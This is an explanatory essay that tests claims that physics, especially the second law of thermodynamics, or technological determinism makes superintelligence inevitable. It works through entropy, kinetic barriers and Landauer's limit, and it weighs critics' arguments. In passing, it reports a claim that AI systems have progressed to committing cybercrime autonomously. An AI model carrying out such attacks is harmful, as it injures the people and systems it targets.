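# Does physics make advanced AI inevitable? Arguments from thermodynamics, self-organisation and technological determinism

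## The argument and the physics it draws on

Some writers argue that physical law makes very capable artificial intelligence inevitable. In their view, the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy does not decrease, drives matter to form increasingly elaborate structures. Stars and molecules came early, living things and brains came much later, and they expect machines that think better than people to come next. A separate argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on physics. It holds that technology follows a fixed course and that people will eventually build whatever they become able to build.

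Many people who don't argue from thermodynamics also believe that advanced AI is inevitable. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, calls the belief widespread and tries to refute it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats it as a narrative that the technology industry's "prophets" push. The thermodynamic version makes a stronger claim than most, because it bases the prediction on a law of nature, so the outcome doesn't depend on what companies or governments plan.

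Advanced AI here means artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is an AI system able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. Given a tax return, a physics problem or a quarrel between two colleagues, it would do about as well as a competent person. *The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from smarter-than-human AI, describes building AI of this generality as the stated goal of the world's leading AI companies. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs already beat the world champion by a wide margin, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in almost every field.

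### Entropy and the second law

Popular accounts, such as Quanta Magazine (2024), usually describe entropy as a measure of disorder. Counting arrangements gives a more exact idea, which Erasmatazz's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2025) introduces with four coins. Each coin lands heads or tails, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 arrangements. Six of them show two heads and two tails, and only one shows four heads. Someone who reports "two heads" without saying which coins has named a macrostate, a set of microscopic arrangements grouped under one observable description.

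Entropy is a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer sees of a system. With four coins, "two heads" has a higher entropy than "four heads" because more arrangements produce it. When all the arrangements are equally likely, physicists write entropy as S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements, ln is the natural logarithm and k is a very small constant. The logarithm is convenient because it lets the entropies of two separate boxes be added, whereas their numbers of arrangements have to be multiplied.

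With more coins the imbalance becomes enormous. There are about 10²⁹ ways for a hundred coins to show exactly fifty heads, but only one way for them to show a hundred. If the box starts with every coin heads up, a good shake will almost certainly leave a mixture, because vastly more of the possible arrangements are mixed. No force pulls the coins towards a mixture. With the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in a glass of water, exceptions are so unlikely that they can be ignored in practice.

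This is the reasoning behind the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system does not, on average, decrease. Whisking an egg disperses the yolk, and another year of whisking will not bring it back together. The words "on average" matter for very small systems, where entropy sometimes falls. If four coins in the box show two heads, one shake in sixteen will leave them showing four heads, a state with lower entropy.

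### Systems, equilibrium and usable energy

The law concerns isolated systems, those that exchange neither energy nor matter with their surroundings. Tea in a stoppered vacuum flask comes close for an hour or so. The same tea in a mug is an open system, because heat and steam leave it. By morning the mug is at room temperature and nothing more happens to it on any scale that a person would notice: the tea has reached equilibrium. A pan of tea on a lit stove is a driven system, one that energy from outside keeps away from equilibrium, and it will stay hot and churning for as long as the gas burns and the pan does not boil dry. (Physicists reserve "closed" for a system that exchanges energy but no matter. Essays on this subject often write "closed" where a physicist would write "isolated".)

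The Earth's surface is a driven system too. It receives sunlight from the Sun's surface, which is at about 5,800 kelvin, and sends roughly the same amount of energy back into space as infrared radiation at about 255 kelvin. A given amount of energy carries more entropy at a lower temperature, so the outgoing radiation carries away around twenty times the entropy that the sunlight brought in. This difference allows processes on Earth to build a great deal of order.

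Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. A lake in summer holds far more energy as heat than a phone battery stores, but that heat can't charge a phone if the surrounding air is at the same temperature. At a constant temperature T, free energy is F = U − TS, where U is the total energy and S is the entropy. The fall in F during a change is the most work any device can get from that change.

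Dissipation is the turning of usable energy into heat, which produces entropy. The Wolfram Institute's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* states, as part of the second law, that mechanical work turns irreversibly into heat. For example, a rider and bicycle of 80 kilograms moving at 5 metres per second have 1,000 joules of energy of motion. Braking to a stop turns that energy into heat in the brake pads, the rims and the air, and it will not set the bicycle rolling again. Entropy gained is heat divided by temperature, so at 20 °C (293 kelvin) the stop produces about 3.4 joules per kelvin.

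### How order can grow without breaking the law

Order can form even though total entropy cannot fall, because entropy can decrease in one place if it increases by at least as much elsewhere. A refrigerator, for example, lowers the entropy of its contents by cooling them, but the heat it releases raises the entropy of the room by at least as much.

Suppose that a refrigerator uses 100 joules of electricity to draw 300 joules of heat out of food at 4 °C (277 kelvin). The food's entropy falls by 300/277, or 1.083 joules per kelvin. The coils at the back release all 400 joules into a kitchen at 22 °C (295 kelvin), whose entropy rises by 400/295, or 1.356 joules per kelvin. The entropy of the house as a whole therefore rises by 0.273 joules per kelvin, even though the entropy inside the refrigerator falls. If the refrigerator used less than about 20 joules of electricity to move the same heat,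 total entropy would fall, which the second law rules out.

A crystal needs no motor to grow. When a gram of water at 0 °C freezes in air at −10 °C, loose molecules lock into a regular lattice and the water's entropy drops by about 1.22 joules per kelvin. Freezing also releases 334 joules of heat, which raises the entropy of the colder air by about 1.27 joules per kelvin, slightly more than the water lost. In air above freezing, total entropy would fall if the water froze, so ice melts instead.

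Living things work within the same limits. The programmer Milewski (2018) points out that one way to unblend an egg is to feed it to a chicken, which can lay a new one. The chicken does this only by increasing the entropy of its environment and, indirectly, of the Sun.

### The claim in its own texts

Both sides accept all of this, including that order can grow in one place if entropy increases elsewhere. Those who argue from thermodynamics that advanced AI is inevitable also claim that the second law itself promotes the growth of order.

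The best-known version of the argument comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began in 2022 and favours faster technological growth. That year, the pseudonymous beff wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy.

Two later essays state the conclusion as a certainty. In *The Singularity as the Natural Culmination of Thermodynamic Complexity*, Rob Hof predicts an intelligence explosion, a stage at which knowledge begins to reproduce itself faster than people can follow, and calls it "the logical outcome of the laws of nature". He first argues that driven systems such as convection cells, forests and cities all maintain their own organisation by heating their surroundings faster. He then turns to the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which uses the entropy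 a process produces to relate the probability of that process to the probability of its reverse. He takes this to mean that configurations which spread energy faster get more "raffle tickets". He also cites the chemist Ilya Prigogine, who gave the name "dissipative structures" to patterns that last only while energy flows through them, and the biophysicist Jeremy England, who proposed that driven matter can reorganise itself to dissipate more energy.

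Hof treats memory as the turning point. Once a structure can store information, as DNA or a brain does, its past becomes "a manual for future energy use", and it can plan how to dissipate energy. Life, culture and technology then follow as stages of one process, and Hof considers the distinction between natural and artificial mostly verbal. By his figures, a human brain performs about ten quadrillion operations a second on twenty watts, while a cluster of Nvidia chips performs a hundred times as many on a thousand times the power, so the chips are still about ten times less efficient. Hof expects silicon to catch up, and says that it will then generate more entropy per joule than biology and so become the statistically favoured kind of configuration. He puts the tipping point between 2027 and 2028, when he expects each round of research to yield enough ideas for more than one further round.

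The other essay is *From the Big Bang to Superintelligence*, which the technology site HackerNoon (2025) listed among its August stories under the pen name 3l4d. 3l4d claims that superintelligence is "thermodynamically inevitable" and that people can do no more about it than bees can do about the beekeeper. Most of the essay is a history. Atomic nuclei formed about three minutes after the Big Bang and whole atoms after about 380,000 years. Stars followed, then heavier elements, self-copying molecules, cells, animals, humans and finally the information that humans produce. Each level is made of the level below. 3l4d calls this process "information crystallization" and expects the next crystal to form from the information people have already accumulated.

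The two essays disagree considerably on the details. Hof looks to data centres, software agents and automated factories, whereas 3l4d doubts that superintelligence will come from a company or university laboratory. It thinks superintelligence will more likely appear by itself in a cloud of information, perhaps without anyone noticing. Hof gives specific years. 3l4d calls the timing random, but observes that the gaps between jumps have shrunk from billions of years to millions and then thousands, and infers that the next jump is not far off. 3l4d is certain that superintelligence will arise somewhere, but not necessarily on Earth, since a nuclear war could scatter the ingredients here.

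### The argument in numbered premises

Underneath the differences lies a common line of reasoning:

1. Total entropy must rise.
2. Ordered structures make it rise faster.
3. Nature therefore favours such structures.
4. More complex and more intelligent structures do this better.
5. AI is the next such structure.

Therefore AI must arise.

Premise 1 is the second law of thermodynamics, applied to the universe or to a system together with its surroundings. Premise 2 is that matter with complex structure in it increases total entropy faster than the same matter would without that structure, given the same supply of energy. Hof writes that "complexity actually accelerates the overall rise in entropy", and 3l4d writes that the quickest way to a bigger mess often involves building small pockets of order. On this view, a forest degrades sunlight faster than bare rock would.

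"Favours" in premise 3 means "makes more probable". The claim is that, of all the ways driven matter might develop, those that dissipate more energy are more likely, which Hof illustrates with raffle tickets. Both essays use language that suggests the universe has wishes, but neither argument depends on this.

The argument needs premise 4, which ranks the structures, because a convection cell in a pan of soup already dissipates energy, and premises 1 to 3 alone would give no reason to expect anything more intelligent. Hof argues that a structure with memory and planning will use more energy, because it can record where energy is and act on that record. 3l4d supports the premise with history, taking the long progression from particles to people as a sign of where things are heading.

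Premise 5 is that AI ranks highest and comes next. The conclusion concerns AGI or superintelligence only if "AI" here means a system at that level, rather than existing language models and chess programs. The conclusion uses "must" in its strongest sense. Hof writes that the Singularity, his name for the intelligence explosion, "was encoded in the universe's initial conditions".

### The argument from technology

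The other argument for inevitability draws on the history of inventions and makes two claims. The first is that inventions come in a fixed order. Nobody could have made a smartphone before there were transistors, radio and small rechargeable batteries, but once those existed, many engineers could take the next step, so the invention did not depend on any one of them. The second is that nobody can refuse an invention for long. A firm that turns down a cheaper method loses customers to one that adopts it, and a country that gives up a weapon still has neighbours that keep it. Together, these claims imply that AGI will arrive when its ingredients are ready, and that abstaining changes only who builds it first. The start-up Mechanize has argued for AI in this way. Such views are called technological determinism, a term that covers both the idea that technology follows its own course, which human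 choice changes little, and the idea that technology determines the course of society.

A related argument concerns the pace of invention more than its order. Borretti traces it to Samuel Butler, who observed in 1863 that machines were improving faster than humans. Its most famous modern form is futurist Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". As *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts, Kurzweil takes an exponential trend in technological progress as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. He expects that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 humans will merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold.

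None of this depends on entropy. A reader could reject all five premises and still think that competition between firms and states will produce AGI, or accept all five and doubt that inventions come in a fixed order. In practice, writers mix the two arguments. Hof derives life from heat flow, then explains the modern period by a loop in which a breakthrough makes people better off, their gains attract capital, and the capital pays for the next breakthrough.

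## What "inevitable" can mean

When Hof and 3l4d call superintelligence inevitable, they mean that it follows from the laws of nature. People who argue from competition between firms and states usually mean that nobody could stop it, which might be true even if the laws of physics didn't tend to produce intelligence. These claims need different evidence, so it helps to separate three senses of "inevitable".

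An outcome is *required by law* if the laws of physics allow no other outcome under stated general conditions. For example, hot tea in a cold room must cool if nothing heats it.

An outcome is *robust* if almost any starting point leads to it. The philosopher of biology John Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), gives the example of a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble would have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so we can't tell from its position where it started.

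An outcome is *unpreventable* if nobody has the power to stop it, so it matters who "nobody" covers. An engineer who resigns from an AI company will not stop AGI, but a government that closes its country's data centres might at least delay it.

An outcome can be inevitable in one sense and not in another. The marble's descent is robust, but anyone can prevent it by holding the marble against the side of the bowl. The impact of an asteroid that is too large and too close to deflect is unpreventable but not robust, because a slightly different path a million years ago would have made it miss. Being required by physical law is the strongest of the three senses. If the laws allow no alternative under certain conditions, no starting point or human choice within those conditions can produce one. The thermodynamic argument would therefore settle a great deal if it worked.

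Robustness comes in degrees. In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposes that the more sensitive a historical event is to initial conditions, the more contingent and less necessary it is. Beatty distinguishes two ways an outcome can be contingent. It may depend on the starting point, or chance events along the way may lead to different outcomes from the same starting point. A fully robust outcome would occur whatever the starting point and whatever chance events followed.

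### Inevitable by when?

A claim of inevitability also needs a date. Borretti observes that the word "inevitable" normally covers the whole future of humanity, a period so long that almost anything will happen in it. He suggests replacing it with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Someone could then say that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable, and other people could check. (Borretti thinks both claims false, mainly because so few companies are able to advance the technology.)

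When a claim of inevitability has no date, people can easily slip from "eventually" to "now". Borretti's example of this fallacy is the argument that we should build superintelligence today because humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now. He compares this to reasoning that, since I will die someday, I might as well die today.

Even the claim that AGI will arrive "eventually" needs more proof than Borretti's remark about long periods implies. Suppose AGI had a 1% chance of arriving each year until it arrived. The chance that it would arrive within n years would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten years, 63% for a hundred and 99.996% for a thousand. But if the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every year, perhaps because a ban kept getting stricter, the chance of AGI *ever* arriving would stay below 2%. A long future makes an event nearly certain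 only if its yearly chance doesn't shrink too fast. An event such as human extinction could also end any chance of AGI if it happened before anyone had built it.

Whether an outcome is inevitable depends on the starting date as well as the deadline. *Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016) describes a view on which the content of science in 2065 was much more settled by 2015 than it had been in 1915, because many paths open in 1915 had since closed. Similarly, AGI might have been easy to avoid in 1950 and be very hard to avoid now.

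### Some familiar cases

The table applies the three senses to ordinary examples.

| Outcome | Required by law? | Robust? | Unpreventable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun rises tomorrow | Yes, given the Earth's orbit and spin | Yes | Yes |
| The Sun eventually runs out of fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes, although the date might be movable |
| A pencil balanced on its point falls | No | Yes | No |
| The pencil falls towards the window | No | No | No |
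| Some animals evolve camera eyes | No | Probably, once animals can sense light | Yes, but only because nobody was there to intervene |
| A European war begins in the summer of 1914 | No | Historians disagree | No |

The Sun shines by fusing hydrogen, and it has enough for roughly another five billion years. A far more advanced civilisation might lengthen that time by removing some of the Sun's mass, but the supply would still be finite, so the Sun cannot shine for ever.

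The pencil is nearly certain to fall, although the laws of physics don't strictly require it to. Classical mechanics allows a perfectly balanced pencil to stand for ever, but any tilt grows. For a pencil 18 centimetres long, the tilt increases about tenfold every quarter of a second, so a pencil that starts a billionth of a radian from vertical falls over in about two and a half seconds. Nearly every starting position therefore ends with the pencil on the table. The direction of the fall depends entirely on the initial tilt, and anyone nearby can prevent the fall by catching the pencil.

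A camera eye uses a lens to focus an image on a layer of light-sensitive cells. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved such eyes separately, which suggests that many evolutionary routes lead to them. The laws of optics make the design useful, but they don't guarantee that a planet will have animals.

Whether a war was inevitable depends on how precisely one describes it. Bakaiev, in a thesis on counterfactual history, points out that "a war between European powers" had many possible causes in the early twentieth century, whereas a war beginning on 28 July 1914 had far fewer. The presence of six assassins in Sarajevo that June made Archduke Franz Ferdinand's death more likely, but all six could have failed. If he had survived, the war might never have happened, or another crisis might have started a similar one a few years later. Even after his death, ministers and monarchs had choices to make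 during July.

Claims about AI vary in the same way. "Machines will eventually outdo people at some kinds of intellectual work" is a much safer prediction than "an American company will build AGI by 2030", and evidence for the broad claim may provide little support for the narrow one.

### Why determinism does not help

A determinist might reply that these distinctions don't matter, because the war and the direction of the pencil's fall were just as fixed as the sunrise. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, takes determinism to be the thesis that at any instant there is exactly one physically possible future. If that is true and someone builds AGI in 2035, then the state of the universe long before humans existed already guaranteed it.

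But suppose governments instead ban AGI in 2030 and the ban holds until the Sun dies. Under determinism, the early universe then guaranteed the ban, along with every vote and inspection that kept it in force. Determinism implies that one of these futures is already settled, but we can't infer from it which one. Becoming a determinist therefore gives someone who thought AGI 70% likely no reason to change that estimate.

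No one can work out the answer from the present state of the world either. While studying three bodies that attract one another by gravity, the mathematician Henri Poincaré found that two almost identical starting states can soon lead to very different motions. *Causality, determinism and predictability* (2026) explains that each exact state still leads to only one future, but any uncertainty about the state can make long-range prediction practically impossible.

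Hof's statement that the Singularity "was encoded in the universe's initial conditions" therefore doesn't set the Singularity apart from other events. If determinism is true, the initial conditions also encoded the First World War and everything else that has happened. The statement also doesn't show that physical law requires the Singularity, because the same laws could have operated on different initial conditions. *Laws of Physics* (2023) discusses a more extreme thesis, strong determinism, on which the laws permit only one complete history of the universe. Some proposed theories of quantum cosmology aim for this. Even if strong determinism were true, AGI would be inevitable only if that single history contained it.

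The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his book *Freedom Evolves* trying to separate determinism from inevitability. "Inevitable", he says in Reason's *Pulling Our Own Strings*, means unavoidable, and a deterministic world can contain plenty of avoiding. If someone throws a baseball at your head, seeing it coming causes you to duck, and ducking causes it to miss. Dennett contrasts this with fatalism, the belief that something will happen whatever you do, which he calls "determinism with you left out".

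Dennett's main illustration is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It has a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. This rule and the starting pattern determine everything that follows. Yet some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, and others, called eaters, destroy gliders and then repair themselves. Dennett argues that the more elaborate patterns people build in this world can avoid harm. Whatever is avoided was avoidable, he reasons, so determinism does not make everything inevitable.

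Steward objects that the harms a pattern avoids never happen, whereas people who worry about determinism are worried about what does happen. She adds that if only one future is physically possible, that future is inevitable in a perfectly good sense.

I think Steward is right about this, but her point doesn't help the argument that AI is inevitable. In her sense, everything that happens is inevitable, including a permanent ban on AI if there is one. People who call AGI inevitable generally mean to set it apart from things that might or might not happen. They also tend to conclude that resisting it is useless, but that would require fatalism, the view that AGI will arrive whatever people do. Determinism doesn't imply fatalism, because what people do is one of the causes of what happens next.

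On Steward's account of the word "could", it may be true that a good golfer who missed a short putt could have holed it, because he had the ability and nothing stood in his way. Similarly, saying that governments could prevent AGI means that they have the ability to do so, whether or not they will use it. To find out whether they have it, one would study their control over chips, companies and borders. Arguments from physics will not settle the question unless they show that physical law requires AGI.

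Predicting an outcome can make it easier to avoid. Interviewed for *An outrageous optimist finds freedom in the cells* (Taylor, 2003), Dennett says that people can avoid more than other animals can because they see further ahead. If people expect AGI within a few years, some will hurry to build it and others will try to stop it, so the forecast affects the outcome.

Robustness is also separate from determinism. Bouterse pictures many possible histories as lines through time. In a deterministic world, lines that start close together may spread apart or draw together, and in a world with real chance, lines that separate may later meet again. The argument for inevitability requires that most of these lines reach AGI, and someone can believe or doubt that without taking a view on determinism.

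### What fast progress shows

AI has advanced quickly. Borretti, who wants to stop superintelligence, writes that within five years AI went from barely being able to write a coherent sentence to committing cybercrime autonomously. In *Re: Riemann*, he also quotes the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The announcement's author describes finding the proof while working with Anthropic's model Claude.

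Some people in the field expect AGI soon. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50% (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). By minimal AGI he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years later.

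All this makes it more likely that AGI will arrive, and soon. It counts heavily against the view that machines can't do difficult intellectual work. It is much weaker evidence about *why* AGI would arrive. Suppose one person thinks that physics requires AGI, and another thinks that companies will probably build it unless governments intervene. Both would have expected rapid progress by 2026, so the progress gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. Either could also accept Legg's 50% estimate.

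The two questions are easy to confuse, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. If the hypothesis is true, it is necessarily true. But nothing in mathematics made it inevitable that anyone would prove it in 2026, or ever. The primes would have been distributed in the same way if there had been no computers or no people.

Likewise, if AGI arrived tomorrow, its arrival would prove that physical law permits it, but not that the laws required it, that most other histories would have reached it, or that nobody could have stopped it. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million was still very unlikely to win. People find this hard to remember after the event. *Altered Pasts reviewed by Cass R. Sunstein* mentions the psychologists' term for this error, "hindsight bias", the judgment that whatever happened was bound to happen.

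## What the second law requires, permits and leaves open

Physical law would require AGI only if it ruled out every future without AGI. The second law rules out a great deal. *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Lieb and Yngvason, 1997) paraphrases three classic versions and notes that all of them concern impossible processes. Clausius held that no process can move heat from a body to a hotter one with no other effect. Kelvin and Planck held that no process can cool a body and do work with no other effect, so a ship can't cross the Atlantic on heat drawn from the sea. Carathéodory held that close to any state of a system there are other states it can't reach while thermally insulated.

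Lieb and Yngvason's own version of the second law also covers what can happen. It concerns changes in a system, from state X to state Y, whose only lasting effect on anything else is that a weight has risen or fallen. They show that such a change is possible if and only if the entropy of Y is at least as great as the entropy of X. The change can be violent, provided the system settles into equilibrium afterwards. But a possible change won't necessarily occur. For example, a falling weight could warm a cup of tea by turning a paddle in it, though tea is rarely warmed that way.

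### One law, many permitted histories

For an isolated system, the second law is ΔS ≥ 0, where ΔS is the change in total entropy. Premise 1 of the thermodynamic argument, that total entropy must rise, is slightly too strong, because the entropy of a system already in equilibrium stays constant. Real processes always raise total entropy at least a little, so this correction does not weaken the argument.

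Most systems of interest exchange heat with a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature T hardly changes. If a system releases heat Q into the bath, the bath's entropy rises by Q/T, so the law becomes ΔS + Q/T ≥ 0. When no work goes in or out, Q equals the energy the system loses, −ΔU. Substituting this and multiplying by T gives ΔU − TΔS ≤ 0, so the system's free energy, F = U − TS, cannot rise. If something outside does work W on the system, the condition is W ≥ ΔF. For example, a charger can raise a phone battery's free energy only by supplying at least as much work as the increase.

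Many different histories satisfy these conditions. For example, a charged phone battery might hold 54,000 joules of free energy in a room at 293 kelvin. If left in a drawer, it runs down over some years. It could instead run a chess program for a day, or a short circuit could empty it in minutes. In each case all the energy ends up as heat in the room, and total entropy rises by 54,000/293, or about 184 joules per kelvin. The second law permits all three histories and gives no reason to expect the chess program.

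Counting microscopic arrangements explains why the battery runs down and never recharges itself, because far more arrangements correspond to a flat battery in a slightly warmer room than to a charged one. But it doesn't explain why one of the three histories happens rather than another either. All three lead to practically the same final state, so the count is the same for each.

The step from premise 1 to premise 3 fails because the second law compares only initial and final states, while premise 3 is that nature favours structures that make entropy rise *faster*. Lieb and Yngvason write in *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that the law "deals only with states". A defender of the argument needs a further principle about rates, such as the proposal that driven systems maximise entropy production, and has to support it separately.

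### Why the law sets no deadline

At room temperature and pressure, graphite, the soft form of carbon in pencils, has less free energy than diamond. A one-carat diamond could release roughly 48 joules by turning into graphite, enough to lift a kilogram nearly five metres. The second law permits this change, but many diamonds are more than a billion years old.

Diamonds last because of a kinetic barrier, an obstacle that makes a change slow even when thermodynamics favours it. To become graphite, the carbon atoms must first break strong bonds, which takes energy that they get back only later. Random thermal motion occasionally supplies enough, but the probability falls steeply as the barrier grows. Thermodynamics gives only the direction of the change, so calculating its speed requires kinetics, the study of rates. In the simplest model, the rate is proportional to exp(−E/RT), where E is the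 height of the barrier per mole, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. With an illustrative barrier of 500,000 joules per mole, the change would run about 10⁷⁵ times more slowly at 298 kelvin than at 2,000 kelvin.

A log surrounded by oxygen is in a similar position. A dry two-kilogram log can release about 30 million joules by burning, but it will lie in a shed for decades without catching fire. A match supplies about a thousand joules, which is enough to ignite one splinter, and the burning splinter then heats the wood beside it.

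The log could also rot. Fungi make enzymes that lower the barrier, and over some years they release about as much energy as the fire would have in an hour. Or the log could be buried in mud and turn into coal, and much of its free energy might then stay underground for 300 million years. The second law permits all of these outcomes. Fire is the fastest, but it is far simpler than a fungus, so even if nature always took the fastest route, that route would not reliably be the most elaborate one.

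Defenders of the thermodynamic argument can reasonably reply that people eventually dug up the coal and burned it, so intelligence released energy that had gone unused for hundreds of millions of years. On this view, intelligence acts like a catalyst, and a world full of unused free energy has a role for it. But this describes what intelligence can do once it exists. The coal lay there all that time without producing intelligence. Whether matter tends to generate its own catalysts depends on chemistry and evolution, and the second law alone can't settle it.

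The claim that the gradient must be used up therefore doesn't support the conclusion that this will happen soon or that thinking machines will do it. It doesn't even guarantee that anything will cross a given barrier before the Sun runs out of fuel.

### Maxwell's demon and the price of a bit

The second law directly affects computers, a connection physicists discovered through a puzzle. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a door between two boxes of gas, letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One box heats and the other cools, although nobody has done any work on the gas. The being, known as Maxwell's demon, seems to lower total entropy just by knowing how fast each molecule is moving.

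Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in 1929. In his version, the demon slides a partition into the middle of a box and notes which half the molecule is in. It then lets the molecule push the partition across the empty half. As the space available to it doubles, the molecule does kT ln 2 of work, using heat from the surroundings. Kelvin and Planck ruled out any process whose only effect is to turn heat into work, but this one also leaves one bit in the demon's memory, "left" or "right". A demon with a finite memory will eventually have to erase such bits to keep going.

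Erasing the bit takes at least as much energy as the demon gained. A memory equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has entropy k ln 2. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one possibility, which reduces its entropy to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that means they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. This is Landauer's principle, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961.

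At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the minimum is

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

Ordinary chips constantly erase bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and the gate keeps no record of which. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that the only way around Landauer's limit is logically reversible computing, in which the outputs always determine the inputs.

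Existing hardware uses far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers, around fifty million times the minimum for erasing one bit. The real gap is a little smaller, because an operation erases more than one bit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten erasures per operation on 8-bit numbers and concludes that chips could become roughly three million times more efficient before reaching the limit. CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors, will probably stop well short of that. Ho and colleagues put its ceiling at about two hundred times the efficiency of 2023 chips, mainly because transistors must hold bits reliably and wires take energy to charge.

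Landauer's principle therefore sets a minimum amount of energy that computation must dissipate as heat when it erases information. It gives no reason to expect computers to exist, and it also held during the billions of years when the Earth had none.

Hof's claim that silicon will generate more entropy per joule than biology is wrong. A joule of heat released at temperature T adds 1/T of entropy, whether it comes from a brain or a chip. Once the heat has spread into a room at 293 kelvin, each joule has added about 0.0034 joules per kelvin. A more efficient chip produces less entropy per operation. It could raise the total only if people responded by running many more operations, which depends on demand.

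### Physics as an argument against superintelligence

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, uses the second law to argue in the opposite direction from Hof. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, Lawrence (2025) imagines the carmakers of 1925 investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel, and suggests that the billions now going into superintelligence may be the modern equivalent. He sees reason to look for a similar law about information because the defeat of Maxwell's demon shows that decisions based on information are subject to thermodynamic limits. If there were such a law, superintelligence as promised might break it, just as a fuelless car would break the second law.

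Lawrence has not derived such a law. His technical paper, *The Inaccessible Game* (2025), builds an imaginary system from four axioms, one of which isolates the system's information from any outside observer. He derives a principle equivalent to Landauer's from this system, but says the work is still far from its goal. In a lecture eleven months later, *Information and Intelligence* (2026), he posed the comparison with perpetual motion as a question.

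Whether Lawrence's comparison is fair depends on what is being promised. He narrows his target in a footnote to a "superintelligence singularity", and the comparison is fair for a machine that improves without limit on a fixed supply of energy. A data centre using a gigawatt at 300 kelvin can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second, however good its software. Forethought likewise treats infinite progress as a product of simplified models and expects every source of improvement to level off.

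The comparison is a weak argument against superintelligence in the ordinary sense. A car without fuel would break the second law at any size or speed, but a human brain does human-level thinking on about twenty watts without breaking it. A gigawatt would be enough to power fifty million brains. Landauer's principle does not limit intelligence to anywhere near the level of the best human.

Tim Dettmers, who studies efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, relies on engineering more than on entropy in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He starts from the claim that computation is physical. A processor has to move data to where it does the arithmetic, and as transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient faster than data transport does. Chips could easily do more arithmetic, he argues, but memory couldn't supply the data for it. The figures in Ho and colleagues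 support him. Fetching a bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes over five hundred times as much energy as an operation on it.

Dettmers then argues that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last. If the price of computation also falls tenfold between steps, every step costs the same. If the price stops falling, a $1 billion step is followed by steps costing $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. He believes that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI, reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as lower-precision arithmetic. In December 2025 he expected scaling to last one or two more years. He expects a superintelligence to face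 the same diminishing returns when it tries to improve itself, and so to fill gaps in ability without runaway growth.

Only some of these limits are physical, including the energy needed to charge a wire and the speed of light, which Ho and colleagues note lets a signal travel at most 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an Nvidia H100 chip. Dettmers calls further scaling "physically infeasible", but the obstacle he describes is rising cost, and how much is too much depends on what buyers will pay. Part of his case against AGI also depends on defining it to include physical work, since he doubts that robots will be worth building for jobs such as folding laundry. A system that matched people at all intellectual work but couldn't fold a shirt would be AGI by Legg's definition but not by Dettmers's.

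Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that sells computing power, answered him within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. The company has an interest in this conclusion. If the training figure is right, using the chips fully would yield at most a fivefold gain, which would postpone Dettmers's limit but not remove it.

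AI progress since then gives little support to Dettmers's suggestion that Google's Gemini models might signal a plateau. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a 2026 debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast, Fu says that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, have crossed a threshold even in writing GPU kernels, the specialised code that runs on these chips. Dettmers himself wrote in January 2026 that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that an AI had written over 95% of the text of his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation. These statements are consistent with the essay's prediction that AI will be useful everywhere. The progress also doesn't test his claim about chip prices, because better software could account for much of it and the two years he allowed for scaling run until the end of 2027.

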